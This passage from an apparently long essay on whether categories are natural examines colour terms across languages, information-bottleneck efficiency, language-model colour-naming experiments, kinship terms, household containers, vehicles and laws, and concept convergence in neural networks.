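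In a typical experiment, people briefly see a colour and, shortly afterwards, try to pick it out from a pair that includes a slightly different colour. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reports that English speakers do better when one colour is green and the other blue than when both are green or both blue. Berinmo speakers have no advantage at the green-blue boundary, but they do have one at the boundary between their own words *nol* (roughly green) and *wor* (roughly yellow).

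In *Color categories*, Roberson, Davidoff and colleagues (2005) studied speakers of Himba in northern Namibia, who also have five basic colour terms. Himba and Berinmo divide colours in broadly similar ways, but *Language and Color Perception* reports that their speakers differed in how they organised colours perceptually, so the two groups did not have the same boundaries.

These effects don't mean that speakers of different languages see different colours, because someone who silently thinks "green" while looking at the first colour can use the word to reject a blue alternative later. Russian speakers, who have separate basic words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*), distinguish two blues faster when the blues have different names. *Language and Color Perception* notes that doing a verbal task at the same time disrupts this advantage. A spatial task doesn't disrupt it. *Increasing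 magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports that Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner measured the smallest differences in hue that people can see and found no correlation between those differences and the positions of category boundaries. The eye therefore doesn't seem to determine where blue ends.

Biology may supply a starting point for colour categories. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* cites evidence that infants who can't yet speak pay more attention when a colour changes to a different category than when it changes within one. Several other animals also seem to sort colours into categories, though researchers failed to find this in baboons.

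Tsimane'–Spanish bilinguals in the Bolivian Amazon provide unusually direct evidence that language can move the boundaries between colours. In Tsimane', people tend to use one word for both green and blue. *Color naming in Tsimane’–Spanish bilinguals indicates that differential experience with content domains* describes a task in which bilinguals chose chips for seven colour terms in each language. Their choices were similar for black, white, red, yellow and green but differed for blue and brown. Because the same people did the task in both languages, differences in eyesight cannot explain the different boundaries.

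### What people need to talk about

The Tsimane' also took part in a study of why languages make more distinctions among some colours than others, *Color naming across languages reflects color use* (Gibson, Futrell and colleagues, 2017). The study measured how well a colour word lets a listener guess which chip the speaker means. This measure, called surprisal, is low for a chip that people consistently give the same name, especially when that name covers few other chips. According to MIT News, warm colours such as red, orange and yellow had lower average surprisal than cool ones in Tsimane', English and Spanish, and in all 110 languages of the World Color Survey. Warm and cool colours take up similar areas of the chart, but most languages divide the warm area into more categories.

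Gibson and colleagues then looked at a large collection of photographs in which people had marked the objects that stood out. These objects tended to be warmer in colour than the rest of the pictures. This suggests that languages have more words for warm colours because people more often need to talk about warm-coloured things. However, viewers may notice an object partly because it is red, so the photographs can't show whether the objects stood out because of their colour or for other reasons.

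The experiments with objects are more convincing. Gibson and colleagues found that the Tsimane' were less likely to use colour words when describing familiar objects, and used them more for artificially coloured objects than for natural ones. This makes sense because a listener who hears "banana" can already guess the colour, whereas a plastic cup could be any colour. Industry therefore gives people more reason to have colour words without changing their eyes or the light around them.

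Need doesn't explain all the differences between colour vocabularies. Many languages have a single word for green and blue, which linguists call a "grue" term, and these languages are more common where people receive a lot of ultraviolet light. Josserand and colleagues (2021) argued that sunlight is an important cause. Hardy, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *Sunlight exposure cannot explain "grue" languages*, agree that the correlation exists but reject this explanation. Societies in sunny regions also differ from others in industry, diet and history, so the correlation alone doesn't show that sunlight is the cause.

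### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck combines these influences in one measure of how well a set of categories trades simplicity against the information it conveys. It treats naming as a message. A speaker sees a colour, forms an uncertain impression of it and says a word, and a listener uses the word to guess the colour. Call the speaker's impression M, the word W and the actual colour U. A good system of words makes the following quantity as small as possible:

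F = I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

I(M; W) is the system's complexity, the number of bits that the word carries about the speaker's impression. Complexity is zero if everything has the same name, and it rises as the language gains words and speakers apply them more precisely. I(W; U) is the system's accuracy, the number of bits that the listener learns about the actual colour. β sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity. The listener can't learn more about the colour from a word than the word carries about the speaker's impression, so accuracy never exceeds complexity, and when β is 1 or below, no system scores better than one with a single word.

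For a small example, take six shades in a row from green (1) to blue (6), and suppose people need to mention all of them equally often. Perception is slightly unreliable. A speaker who seems to see shade 3 gives it a probability of 1/2, and gives 1/4 each to shades 2 and 4. A shade at either end gets 3/4, and its only neighbour gets 1/4. The table compares five ways of naming the shades:

| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F when β = 1.6 | F when β = 2.2 |
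|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all six | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words: 1–3 and 4–6 | 1.00 | 0.73 | −0.17 | −0.61 |
| Two words: 1–2 and 3–6 | 0.92 | 0.65 | −0.12 | −0.51 |
| Two words: odd shades and even shades | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Three words: 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 | 1.58 | 1.04 | −0.09 | −0.71 |

Lower values of F are better. Of these five systems, two equal halves are best when β is between about 1.37 and 1.86, and three words are best above that. A third word adds 0.58 bits of complexity but only 0.31 bits of accuracy, so it is worth having only if people value accuracy enough. The best number of colour words differs between the last two columns, even though the shades and the speakers' eyes are the same.

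In the table, giving one name to the odd shades and another to the even shades worsens F by more than a bit, because neighbouring shades are easy to confuse and now have different names. Moving the boundary between green and blue by one shade worsens F by only 0.05 bits when β is 1.6. Efficiency therefore strongly favours categories made of neighbouring colours, but only weakly favours a particular boundary.

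The best place for a boundary also depends on which shades people need to mention. If nobody ever mentioned shades 4 to 6, a boundary after shade 3 would be useless, and a good two-word system would divide the first three shades instead.

### How close real languages come

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, applied this measure to English and the languages of the World Color Survey. They treated each impression of a colour as a cloud around one of the 330 chips in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance represents how different two colours look to people. For every value of β, they calculated the best possible naming system, and these systems together form a curve that marks the limit for any language. They then found the value of β that best suited each language, took the difference between the language's F and the best possible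 F at that β, and divided it by β.

The languages came close to the curve. Small changes in β accounted for much of the difference between them, so a language with few colour terms and one with many can both be efficient, at different levels of complexity. As β rises, the best systems change in a sequence that *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) describes as roughly matching Berlin and Kay's order. The best systems can also assign names by probability, which explains why people are often inconsistent about colours near a boundary. If some speakers call a blue-green "blue" and others call it "green", the disagreement isn't necessarily a flaw in the system.

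This result rules out far more than Berlin and Kay's order does, since it gives a numerical score to every conceivable system. But it supports a weaker form of naturalness than it seems to, because CIELAB was built from human judgements and the calculation therefore assumes human colour vision. A surface reflects different amounts of light at different wavelengths. The human eye reduces this light to the responses of three kinds of receptor, so two surfaces that reflect quite different mixtures can look identical to us. Most birds have four kinds of receptor and would see some of those surfaces as different colours, so the best system for birds might have boundaries that people couldn't see.

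The calculation also depends on how often people talk about each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated with a statistical method rather than from recorded conversations. Gibson's work suggests that people in a village without plastic or paint may have quite different needs from people in a city, so a language that looks slightly inefficient might suit its speakers perfectly, or one that looks efficient might suit them less well. A score near the best possible is also less impressive if many different systems can achieve it, as both boundaries in the six-shade example nearly do.

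Researchers also disagree about how languages become efficient without anyone calculating F. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, a 2024 article, used neural networks that learned colour words from earlier networks and also used them to communicate. These networks arrived at efficient systems similar to human ones, but networks that only learned from one another or only communicated did not. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, describe the underlying dispute over whether learners favour informative systems or only simple ones. If learners favour only simple ones, the pressure to be informative must come from communication between speakers and listeners.

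*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks playing a colour-identification game reached a balance of complexity and accuracy close to that of human languages. The result depended on making the networks communicate with separate symbols, like words, instead of a continuous signal. The researchers concluded that efficient naming doesn't depend on human biology. That is reasonable for the balance between complexity and accuracy, but it doesn't follow that a creature with different eyes would put colour boundaries in the same places.

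### Colour naming in language models

Large language models learn mostly from text, so they can be used to test how far colour categories can be learned without sight. An earlier study, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave models the numerical codes web designers use for colours and asked them to choose among 15 colour names, in English or in Russian. GPT-4 and several other models recovered the naming systems of both languages. A single model could therefore divide the same codes in two ways, which suggests it had learned both conventions from text.

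Imel and Zaslavsky (*Evolution and compression in LLMs*, 2025; ICLR 2026) tried to distinguish copying of this kind from a general preference for efficient categories. They first gave 39 models from six families the survey's 330 chips, one at a time, as red, green and blue values. They asked each model to choose among 14 English colour names for each chip, then compared the answers with those of English speakers.

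No model matched the English system perfectly. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close, but many others did badly despite being trained on vast amounts of English. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally did better, though Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, still fell well short. Two of the models that missed the English system produced categories more like those of small unwritten languages in the survey. The researchers also tested copies of Olmo 2 saved at different points in its training. Most of the improvement came soon after the start of a second training stage, which used selected data that included examples of following instructions.

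The main experiment replaced the English colour words with made-up ones, copying a 2013 study by Jing Xu and colleagues. In that study, people learned made-up words from a few random examples, then named all 330 chips. Some of each person's answers were used to teach the next person, in chains of 13 "generations". The twenty chains, each with two to six words, began with random systems and ended with systems that resembled those of real languages. A later analysis found that the systems had also become highly efficient.

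Imel and Zaslavsky replaced the people with four of the better models. They gave each model six examples per word, such as three numbers followed by the label "Tovo", without saying that the numbers were colours. All four models turned random systems into efficient ones, typically within about four generations. Only Gemini produced systems as varied in complexity as human languages, while the other three settled on simple ones with few distinctions. A condition with 14 words and 84 examples was too hard for most of the models.

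Several checks make it less likely that Gemini's result is trivial. Rotating its final systems around the circle of hues made them significantly less efficient and less like human languages, although the same test was inconclusive for the other models. With 14 words, Gemini also did better than a simple program that gives each chip the label of the most similar example, while the other models did worse. Of 20 chains run with four smaller models, 19 ended with one word for everything, so passing words down a chain doesn't produce good categories by itself.

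This is evidence that at least one model tends towards efficient, human-like colour categories even when it can't simply repeat English words. It is much weaker evidence that a mind with no human influence would do the same. The training data contained countless colour codes beside colour names, in web pages and elsewhere, and a model could recognise three numbers between 0 and 1 as a colour without being told. Two results in the paper point that way:

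- All the models did badly at naming in English when the colours came as CIELAB coordinates. CIELAB represents human perception better than amounts of red, green and blue do, but far less text on the internet uses it.
- Gemini struggled to categorise circles of different sizes, each with a spoke at a different angle, when it received the size and angle as numbers. It managed only when it saw pictures. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that no text online would have taught it what such numbers look like.

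Training on human text could therefore still explain the colour result, and Imel and Zaslavsky leave the origin of the preference open. The human chains have a similar weakness, because the adults in them already spoke a language with colour words. Prior exposure to colour words might also explain why learning alone was enough for people and for Gemini but not for the networks in the 2024 article. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a model trained on text without colour words or colour codes, though removing them all would be hard.

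Networks trained on images are less exposed to colour words than networks trained on text. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports that colour categories arose in a network trained to recognise objects. But people still chose which kinds of object the network had to recognise, and took the photographs with cameras designed for human vision.

### Uncles and grandmothers

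Kin terms group separate individuals, whereas colour terms divide a continuous space. In 2012 Charles Kemp and Terry Regier compared how languages name 56 relatives, 24 of a woman and 32 of a man. These ranged from grandparents to grandchildren and included aunts and uncles, as well as the man's nieces and nephews, but not cousins. There are about 10^55 ways to sort 56 relatives into categories. The anthropologist George Murdock had collected kin terms for 566 languages, with complete information for 487. Those 487 languages used 410 different systems, and the most common system occurred only six times.

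Kemp and Regier measured the complexity and communicative cost of kinship systems. A system's complexity is the smallest number of rules needed to define all its terms from basic ideas such as "parent" and "female". For example, one rule defines a mother as a female parent, and another defines a grandmother as a parent's mother. Communicative cost is the average amount of extra information a listener needs to identify the relative the speaker means. If a speaker has two grandmothers and is equally likely to mention either, a listener who hears "my grandmother" needs one more bit to tell which one is meant.

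English and Northern Paiute, an Indigenous language of the western United States, group uncles differently. In Alice's family tree, each parent has an older and a younger brother. In English, all four men are called "uncle", so if each is equally likely to be the one meant, a listener needs two more bits of information to identify him. Northern Paiute has separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, so the listener needs only one more bit.

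Northern Paiute also merges relatives that English keeps apart. Alice and her mother's mother call each other by the same word, so one term covers both a grandmother and a grandchild. Overall, the English system needs 15 rules and the Northern Paiute system needs 24, but Northern Paiute terms identify relatives more precisely.

A system counts as near-optimal if few alternatives are at least as good on both measures and better on one. Kemp and Regier couldn't check all 10^55 possible systems, so they compared the real ones with a large sample and with 830 million systems built from categories that occur in more than two real languages. In both comparisons, most real systems were near-optimal. Swapping the terms for different groups of relatives, such as siblings and a mother's siblings, usually made a real system worse.

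The measures depend on choices that favour some systems over others. The basic ideas came from earlier work on kinship, and a different set of ideas could make other systems look simple. Kemp and Regier also used collections of English and German text to estimate how often people mention each relative, and applied those estimates to all 487 languages. People in a society where a boy inherits from his mother's brother presumably mention that uncle more often than Germans do, so using the same estimates for every language may make some well-adapted systems look inefficient.

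Levinson (2012) objected that social functions and descent from earlier cultures also shape kin terms. Kemp and Regier accepted the point about social functions, and kin systems tend to vary with local patterns of marriage and residence. Related languages can share a system because they inherited it, so they are poor independent evidence. Murdock reduced this problem by leaving out closely related languages with similar systems, but some of the languages he kept could still be distantly related. *On the Optimality of Discrete Object Naming* (2025) still treats kinship as one of several domains in which most possible systems do not occur.

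### Where blue ends

The conditions for a natural latent explain why the category "blue" differs from the colour of a particular wall. If a wall is evenly painted, the exact shade of the paint is a natural latent over two large pieces of it. Either piece reveals the shade, so redundancy holds. Once the shade is known, small stains on one piece are of little help in predicting stains on the other, so mediation holds.

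The word "blue" meets the redundancy condition, because either piece is enough to tell whether the wall is blue, but it fails mediation because it leaves out information the pieces share. If the paint is equally likely to be any of the six shades in the earlier example, and someone learns only that it is one of the three called "blue", each piece still carries 1.58 bits of information about the other. Redundancy doesn't favour one language's word over another's either, because a Berinmo speaker can also name the wall from either piece. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem therefore suggests that English and Berinmo speakers could translate exact shades, provided they make the same predictions about what they see, but it doesn't imply that they would have the same word.

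Kin terms work similarly. Northern Paiute speakers could easily define the English word "uncle" as a mother's or father's brother, because both languages build their categories from the same facts about parents, sex and birth. These shared facts make translation possible, but they don't determine which relatives should have the same name. Some kin categories may still be natural within a society. If mothers' brothers arrange marriages and pass on property, people can predict a good deal about how a man will treat his sister's children, and the category "mother's brother" becomes more like a cluster. The same category is much less predictive in a society without those customs.

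"Blue" could also become a cluster if the colours of things in the world fell into separate groups, with few things in between. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* tests a related idea by searching for the colour categories that best predict what kind of object a photograph shows, using 91 kinds of object and the average colour of each example. The method found some distinct colour classes but had clear shortcomings. Even if it had succeeded completely, the categories would depend on which objects people chose to photograph and label.

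The evidence favours a limited set of good ways to divide each domain over a single natural one. Languages nearly always group neighbouring colours together, centre many of their colour categories on similar shades, and distinguish warm colours more finely than cool ones. Within those limits, the number of words and the exact boundaries vary with what people need to talk about and the language they inherit. Human eyes also help determine which divisions of colour are good, so colour categories fit the definition of convergent abstractions better than that of natural latents.

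## Cups, chairs, vehicles and laws: categories of things people make

Dogs' legs and livers evolved, whereas people design chairs for sitting. If people give chairs their properties, perhaps they also invent the category. A commenter raised this worry in the discussions of natural latents. Rocking chairs, stools, office chairs and aeroplane seats look very different. Their suitability for one sitting person seems to unite them, which is a different kind of unity from that of dogs or the molecules of a gas.

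### What one chair reveals about another

A good way to test whether chairs are a natural category is to ask what someone could infer about a chair they haven't seen. This is a better test than comparing large random batches of chairs, because even batches from a heap of firs and spoons resemble each other. The position and shape of a single chair are natural latents over its pieces, but this doesn't make chairs in general a natural category.

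Someone who hears that there is a chair in the next room can infer that its seat is probably 40 to 50 centimetres above the floor and about as wide as one person. The chair probably also has a back, holds an adult's weight and is light enough to carry. Nearly all of this follows from what chairs are for and the size of human bodies. The listener can't infer what the chair is made of, how many legs it has or what holds it together, and even someone who has taken apart an office chair learns almost nothing about the inside of a wicker one. Dogs have much more internal structure in common, so a vet who has operated on one dog knows roughly where to find the liver in every other dog.

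Mediation also works less well for chairs. If a chair has wheels, it probably swivels and has a lever for adjusting its height. Suppose half the chairs in a building are office chairs with wheels and levers, and the other half are wooden chairs with neither. Someone who already knows that an object is one of these chairs still gains a full bit of information about whether it has a lever by checking for wheels. Dog breeds cause a similar problem, but all breeds share thousands of traits that have nothing to do with why people keep dogs.

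The repair proposed for "tree" works here too. If the parts are kinds of chair, such as dining chairs, office chairs and rocking chairs, then what they share is roughly the list of things our listener could infer. Trees resemble one another because they all compete for light, and chairs do because they all have to support the same sort of body. This dependence on the human body also limits which minds we should expect to have the concept. Aliens who had never met a human would have no use for it. Aliens who studied us closely would notice that the heights of chairs, desks and stairs all depend on the length of human legs, and would easily recognize chairs as part of that pattern.

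Narrower categories of things people make can fit the definition better than species do. Suppose a factory moulds a million identical plastic garden chairs. Anyone who measures one knows the dimensions of all the others to within about a millimetre, so a single chair is a good enough part, whereas with dogs each part had to be a batch of 1,000. Once an observer knows the design, scratches on one chair don't help to predict scratches on another. The design plays the same role as Alice's green lines. People name some designs, such as car models, but words like "chair" and "cup" cover thousands of unrelated ones.

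### Purpose as a hidden cause

Some psychologists think that a chair is a chair because its maker intended it to be one. If so, the maker's purpose is a hidden cause, much like the hidden nature that people attribute to a species. It would also make a reasonable latent variable, because it explains why a seat, a back and sturdy legs occur together, and people can usually infer it from several features. Hampton et al., in *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts* (2009), describe this view but point out that people also consider how an object looks.

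The same study, which Hampton (2024) summarises in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, compared made things with animals by asking people to imagine mixtures of two categories. As the features of a building changed from those of a church to those of an art gallery, people became steadily less likely to call it a church. The probabilities of their calling it a church and calling it an art gallery tended to add up to one. But when an imaginary animal had features of two species, people were reluctant to put it in either.

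People therefore seem to treat buildings between a church and a gallery as belonging partly to both categories, while they expect a gap between species. They are right, since real churches do become galleries and few animals are halfway between two species. The results fit the idea that concepts match clusters in the world, and they also suggest that many categories of made things have no natural boundary.

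Young children may make a similar distinction. *Conceptual and linguistic biases in children's word learning* reports four studies of how preschoolers interpret new labels. If the experimenter said that two animals shared internal properties, children who heard two labels for them were less likely to assume that nothing could be both. For made objects, information about insides or functions had no effect on four-year-olds. But in other experiments, four-year-olds named a new object by its function when the function explained the object's structure. Purpose may therefore matter to children mainly when they can see how it shaped the object.

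Adults aren't very consistent in how they categorize things people make. Hampton found that people agree that a child's car seat is a chair and that chairs are furniture, but typically deny that a car seat is furniture. In another of his studies, 54% of people agreed that a lift is a vehicle, yet 82% of a different group agreed that it is "a machine that is also a vehicle". If "vehicle" had a fixed meaning, the second figure should be no higher than the first, because anything that is both a machine and a vehicle is a vehicle. Hampton proposes that people compare an object with a list of typical features, and that the wording of the question changes the list. A car seat has a seat and a back, like a chair, but people don't use it to furnish a home.

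These results count against the claim that the word "furniture" always refers to the same cluster. They count less strongly against the claim that clusters exist, because a word can shift between several of them. Languages also divide seats differently. English speakers separate seats for one person (chairs) from seats for several (sofas), while Chinese speakers separate hard seats (*yizi*) from upholstered ones. Both distinctions are easy to see, and neither is mistaken.

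### Sixty containers

Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues tested how far such differences go in a 1999 study of household containers. They photographed 60 common containers, most of which were things English speakers would call bottles or jars, or things that resembled them. Speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentinian Spanish named each container and sorted the photographs into piles by similarity in appearance, in function or overall. The researchers could then compare how each group sorted the containers with how it named them.

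The three groups largely agreed about similarity. For overall similarity, the correlations between pairs of groups were about 0.9, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The names matched much less well, as the most common name for each container shows:

| Language | Number of names | Largest categories |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | jar (19), bottle (16), container (15) |
| Spanish | 15 | *frasco* (28), *envase* (6), *bidón* (6) |
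| Chinese | 5 | *ping* (40), *guan* (10), *tong* (5) |

The 60 containers form 1,770 pairs. In Chinese, 48% of these pairs share a name, compared with 23% in English. If we score each pair 1 when its members share a name and 0 when they don't, this difference alone limits the correlation between the English and Chinese scores to about 0.58, even if every pair that shares an English name also shares a Chinese one. In Spanish, 24% of pairs share a name, almost the same as in English, but the containers are grouped differently, with one large category and many tiny ones, including one for baby bottles (*mamadera*).

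A defender of natural categories can argue that speakers of all three languages understand containers in much the same way and differ only in what they call them. A Chinese speaker who calls 40 of the containers *ping* can still see that some have narrow necks and others wide mouths, and sorts them accordingly. A study of names alone would have greatly exaggerated how differently the three groups think.

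But people can agree about how similar objects are without agreeing on how to categorize them, just as two people can agree about the distance between every pair of towns in a country but disagree about where to draw its provinces. The sorting results don't show that "bottle" is a better group than *frasco* or *ping*. The argument from word learning further weakens the defender's case, because children in all three countries learn their words for containers. Either the short list of meanings that children consider includes *ping* and *frasco* as well as "bottle", or children can build such categories as they go. The groups could also have agreed about similarity because people have similar eyes and hands, or because people in all three countries buy similar factory-made goods.

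I think the second reading is stronger for bottles and jars. But Malt and colleagues deliberately chose containers whose types shade into one another. Names would presumably agree better for a set that mixed containers with hammers and umbrellas, because few objects lie between those groups. So the study is good evidence that people can share a sense of similarity without sharing categories, but it doesn't show that all categories of made things vary this much.

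### How names pass from one container to the next

Part of the disagreement may come from the history of the names. People often give a new object the name of something similar, and they may later extend that name to something that resembles the new object. Linguists call this process chaining. The first and last objects in a chain can be quite unlike each other.

An invented example shows how chaining can produce different categories from the same similarities. Suppose containers differ only in the width of their mouths. People already call one with a 2-centimetre mouth a "bottle" and one with a 12-centimetre mouth a "jar". Three new containers then arrive, with mouths of 5, 7.5 and 10 centimetres, and each takes the name of the most similar container already named.

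- If they arrive from narrowest to widest, the 5-centimetre container is closest to the bottle and becomes a bottle. The 7.5-centimetre one is then closest to the 5-centimetre one, so it also becomes a bottle. The 10-centimetre one is closest to the original jar and becomes a jar.
- If they arrive from widest to narrowest, the 10-centimetre container becomes a jar, and so does the 7.5-centimetre one, which is closest to it. The 5-centimetre one is now 2.5 centimetres from a jar and 3 from the bottle, so it becomes a jar too.

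Two communities could therefore own the same five containers and agree on every difference between them, yet name two of them differently because each community got the containers in a different order.

Xu, Regier and Malt (2016), in *Historical semantic chaining and efficient communication*, looked for chaining in existing data on how speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese name and sort household containers. To estimate when each of 60 containers came into use, they searched American English books from 1800 to 2000 for the most common English phrase for it, such as "peanut jar". They found evidence of chaining, but the resulting categories still support efficient communication, which long chains of dissimilar objects could have prevented.

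The dates are the weakest part of this study. Xu and colleagues used the English dates for all three languages because historical texts in Spanish and Chinese were sparser. But peanut jars may have reached Shanghai or Buenos Aires decades after Boston, and people can use an object long before its name appears in books. These errors probably make the order of arrival less accurate for Spanish and Chinese than for English. If chaining did produce much of the variation, accurate local dates should predict each language's names better than the English dates do.

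*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* reports that Dutch and French names for containers are also close to the best possible, as measured by the information bottleneck. As with colours, efficiency allows many sensible systems. In the invented example, both communities end up with two unbroken ranges of mouth widths. Chaining can help determine which sensible system a community gets.

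### Minivans and pickup trucks

Wentworth and Lorell accept that people can change the categories of things they make, but deny that this makes the categories arbitrary. Their example is a set of vehicles that forms two clusters, minivans and pickup trucks. People could change the clusters by building enough vehicles with properties in between, but not by merely deciding to group the existing ones differently.

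The six sticks from the discussion of clustering, which measure 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13 centimetres, show the difference between making new things and relabelling existing ones. Cutting three more sticks of 6, 7 and 8 centimetres would add a third group that anyone could find by measuring. Calling the 3-centimetre stick "long" would still leave it much closer in length to the 2-centimetre stick than to the 11-centimetre one, and people who used the new label to guess a stick's length would guess less accurately.

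This is a good answer to the claim that categories must be arbitrary when people made the things in them. Breeders shape dogs, but nobody thinks the difference between a poodle and a greyhound is only a way of looking at them. It also explains how a category can be real but temporary. A cluster of vehicles might last only as long as carmakers keep building and repairing them, but a future archaeologist could still rediscover the cluster from a scrapyard.

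The argument works best when the clusters are far apart and most properties give the same clusters, and less well when people disagree about which properties to count. The United States long charged a tariff of 25% on imported cargo vans but only 2.5% on passenger vehicles. Ford imported its Transit Connect vans with rear seats in place, then removed the seats from many of them after they cleared customs. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that these were cargo vehicles. Ford and the customs service knew the same facts about the vans but disagreed about whether the seats at the border mattered more than the use Ford had designed the vans for. Further measurement of the vans could not have settled that disagreement.

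The bottles and jars are a similar case, because English and Chinese speakers grouped the same objects differently. Wentworth and Lorell's account of clustering allows for this, since they expect a few stable solutions instead of exactly one. But the container study didn't test whether *ping* and *frasco* are stable solutions, and in a region with few gaps, a great many boundaries may be reasonable.

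### Whether an alien would have to know the law

Wentworth and Lorell argue that even laws, which a society can change with a vote, are natural in an important sense. If citizens, police officers and courts mostly agree about what the law is and apply it consistently, an observer could learn the rules from any large group of them, so the redundancy condition holds. Any natural latent over these groups must therefore include the rules. Aliens who organised their model of human society around natural latents would have to represent our laws.

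The side of the road on which people drive, for example, is pure convention, yet anyone can learn it by watching a few dozen drivers in a country, watching a different few dozen, or reading the verdicts of a traffic court. A driver who privately decides that the rule is different will soon face oncoming traffic, because the rule doesn't change unless everybody else drives differently too.

The crime of receiving stolen goods is less visible. When Hampton served on a London jury, the judge explained that the jurors could convict only if they were sure that the accused had the property, that somebody had previously stolen it, and that the accused knew this. Each condition either holds or doesn't, so there are eight possible combinations, and only one justifies a conviction. An alien who knew to record all three conditions could work out the rule from a modest number of trials. One who recorded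 only what people possessed and where it came from would see apparently identical cases end differently, and would need some concept of knowledge before it could learn this law.

Redundancy also holds only for the rules people apply. If most drivers on a road go 10 kilometres an hour above the limit and the police let them, the traffic shows the speed the police tolerate, while the road signs and the statute show the legal one. The people who apply a law also don't always agree about what it covers. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether a rule against vehicles in a park covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Any group of judges would exclude an ordinary car, but two groups might well disagree about roller skates. Hampton mentions electric scooters as a recent invention that forced legislators to update their rules. In such cases, no shared answer exists for an alien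 to discover until a court or legislature supplies one.

### What the argument about laws leaves out

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument ignores the mediation condition. This matters because knowing the law doesn't come close to making the police and the courts independent. Police officers and judges speak the same language, eat similar food and went to similar schools, so even someone who knew every statute could learn a lot about judges by studying police officers. Wentworth and Lorell reply that for something as abstract as a law, independence usually requires taking a stack of lower-level facts as given. That is plausible, but nobody has written down the stack for a real law. Until someone does, the argument shows only that the law is part of what these people share, not that it is a unit separate from everything else they have in common.

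The argument also assumes that a natural latent over these people exists. This assumption matters less than it seems to, because the earlier proof covers any latent that makes the parts independent, natural or not. The alien therefore needs only some set of variables that accounts for everything the police and the courts have in common, and that set will include the law. The alien must also make the same predictions as we do about what both groups will do. For example, an alien who watched cities from orbit and cared only about heat and light could ignore the law.

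Under this argument, a law is natural only relative to a society that already has it. Aliens would have to study Britain to learn that people there drive on the left, and France to learn that people there drive on the right, because they couldn't work out either rule from physics or human anatomy. Laws are arbitrary in the same way as Alice's random green lines. One commenter extended that example by imagining that many painters adopt Alice's lines, other painters adopt different ones, and each style becomes popular with people in a particular profession. The lines would still be arbitrary, but a visitor who saw them on somebody's wall could guess the owner's profession, so it would be useful to have a concept for them.

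The argument applies to a particular law, such as Britain's rule about driving on the left. It doesn't show that "law" is a natural category across societies, or that every society will have a concept of theft. To test those claims, researchers would have to treat whole societies as the parts and find out what they can learn about one society's rules from those of another with which it had little contact. Some rules might pass this test because people everywhere face similar problems, just as chairs share a seat height because people everywhere have similar legs. Others, like which side of the road to drive on, would fail.

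Within those limits, the argument refutes the idea that a category must be a matter of individual opinion just because people created what it describes. A tourist who thinks speed limits are a social fiction still gets fined for speeding, and an alien would need to know the limit to predict the fine. The same is true of money and marriage, at least where banks and registrars treat them consistently. It is less true of words such as "furniture", because nobody enforces their meaning and people can go on disagreeing about whether a car seat is furniture without any consequences.

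## Everyday objects in neural networks

A trained neural network can supply evidence for an argument about chairs or laws, whereas an imaginary alien can only illustrate it. A network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the program does some task well, such as filling in the missing part of a photograph. Nobody has to specify which concepts it uses. It has no body or ancestors, so if something like "dog" appears inside it, an innate human habit of attention can't be the direct cause.

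People still influence nearly everything a network learns from. They write the labels and the text, and they choose what to photograph. They point cameras at dogs and chairs, usually center them in the picture, and seldom photograph the carpet between two chairs. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI engineer who had trained many generative models and concluded that almost any large enough model, trained for long enough on the same data, converges to the same point. If he is right, agreement between two networks may be better evidence about their data than about the world. *An Ontology of Representations* similarly argues that current systems converge on the human-scale world as it appears through human instruments and theories.

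### Pointing at a concept with a few pictures

Logan Zoellner's 2022 post *Natural Categories Update* was an early attempt to use image generators as evidence for natural categories, through a technique called textual inversion. A generator turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space of possible meanings. The user supplies a few pictures of something the generator has no word for, such as a particular teapot. A search then adjusts the position of a made-up word until the generator produces similar pictures, while the generator's other settings stay fixed. The technique also works for styles of painting.

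Zoellner asked what would follow if an "extremely strong" version of the hypothesis were true. In this version, a concept is natural if someone can convey it in a few words or pictures to a person who already has it. Trained networks would also contain that concept, and people could map it from one network to another. He doubted that this version would cover ideas as nebulous as "friendly intelligence".

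The evidence resembles the argument from word learning. A few pictures are enough to find the right position only because the generator already has an organised representation of pictures. But the first part of the claim can't be right as stated, because "three-legged grey dogs" takes only a few words and membership in that group predicts hardly anything new. Textual inversion doesn't single out natural categories either, because a space with hundreds of dimensions contains a great many arbitrary positions, including one for a particular teapot. A better test would compare how well the technique extends to new examples after using pictures of several dogs and after using pictures of a mixture of firs and spoons.

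Two commenters on the post raised further problems. One pointed out that networks trained on human data are easy to interpret, since anything that learns the patterns in such data has a reason to divide it up as people do. He expected more trouble with systems like MuZero, which learns games by playing against itself. The other thought the original worry was about identifying actual objects in the physical world, not pictures of them. A generator that has found the position for a teapot has learned what teapots look like in photographs, but that doesn't amount to knowing that they hold tea.

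### How researchers compare two networks

The idea of mapping concepts between networks already had some support. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a simple trained adapter to join the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another. The combined network worked well even when one half had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places. However, early layers, which detect things like edges, were easier to swap than later ones, where we would expect to find categories.

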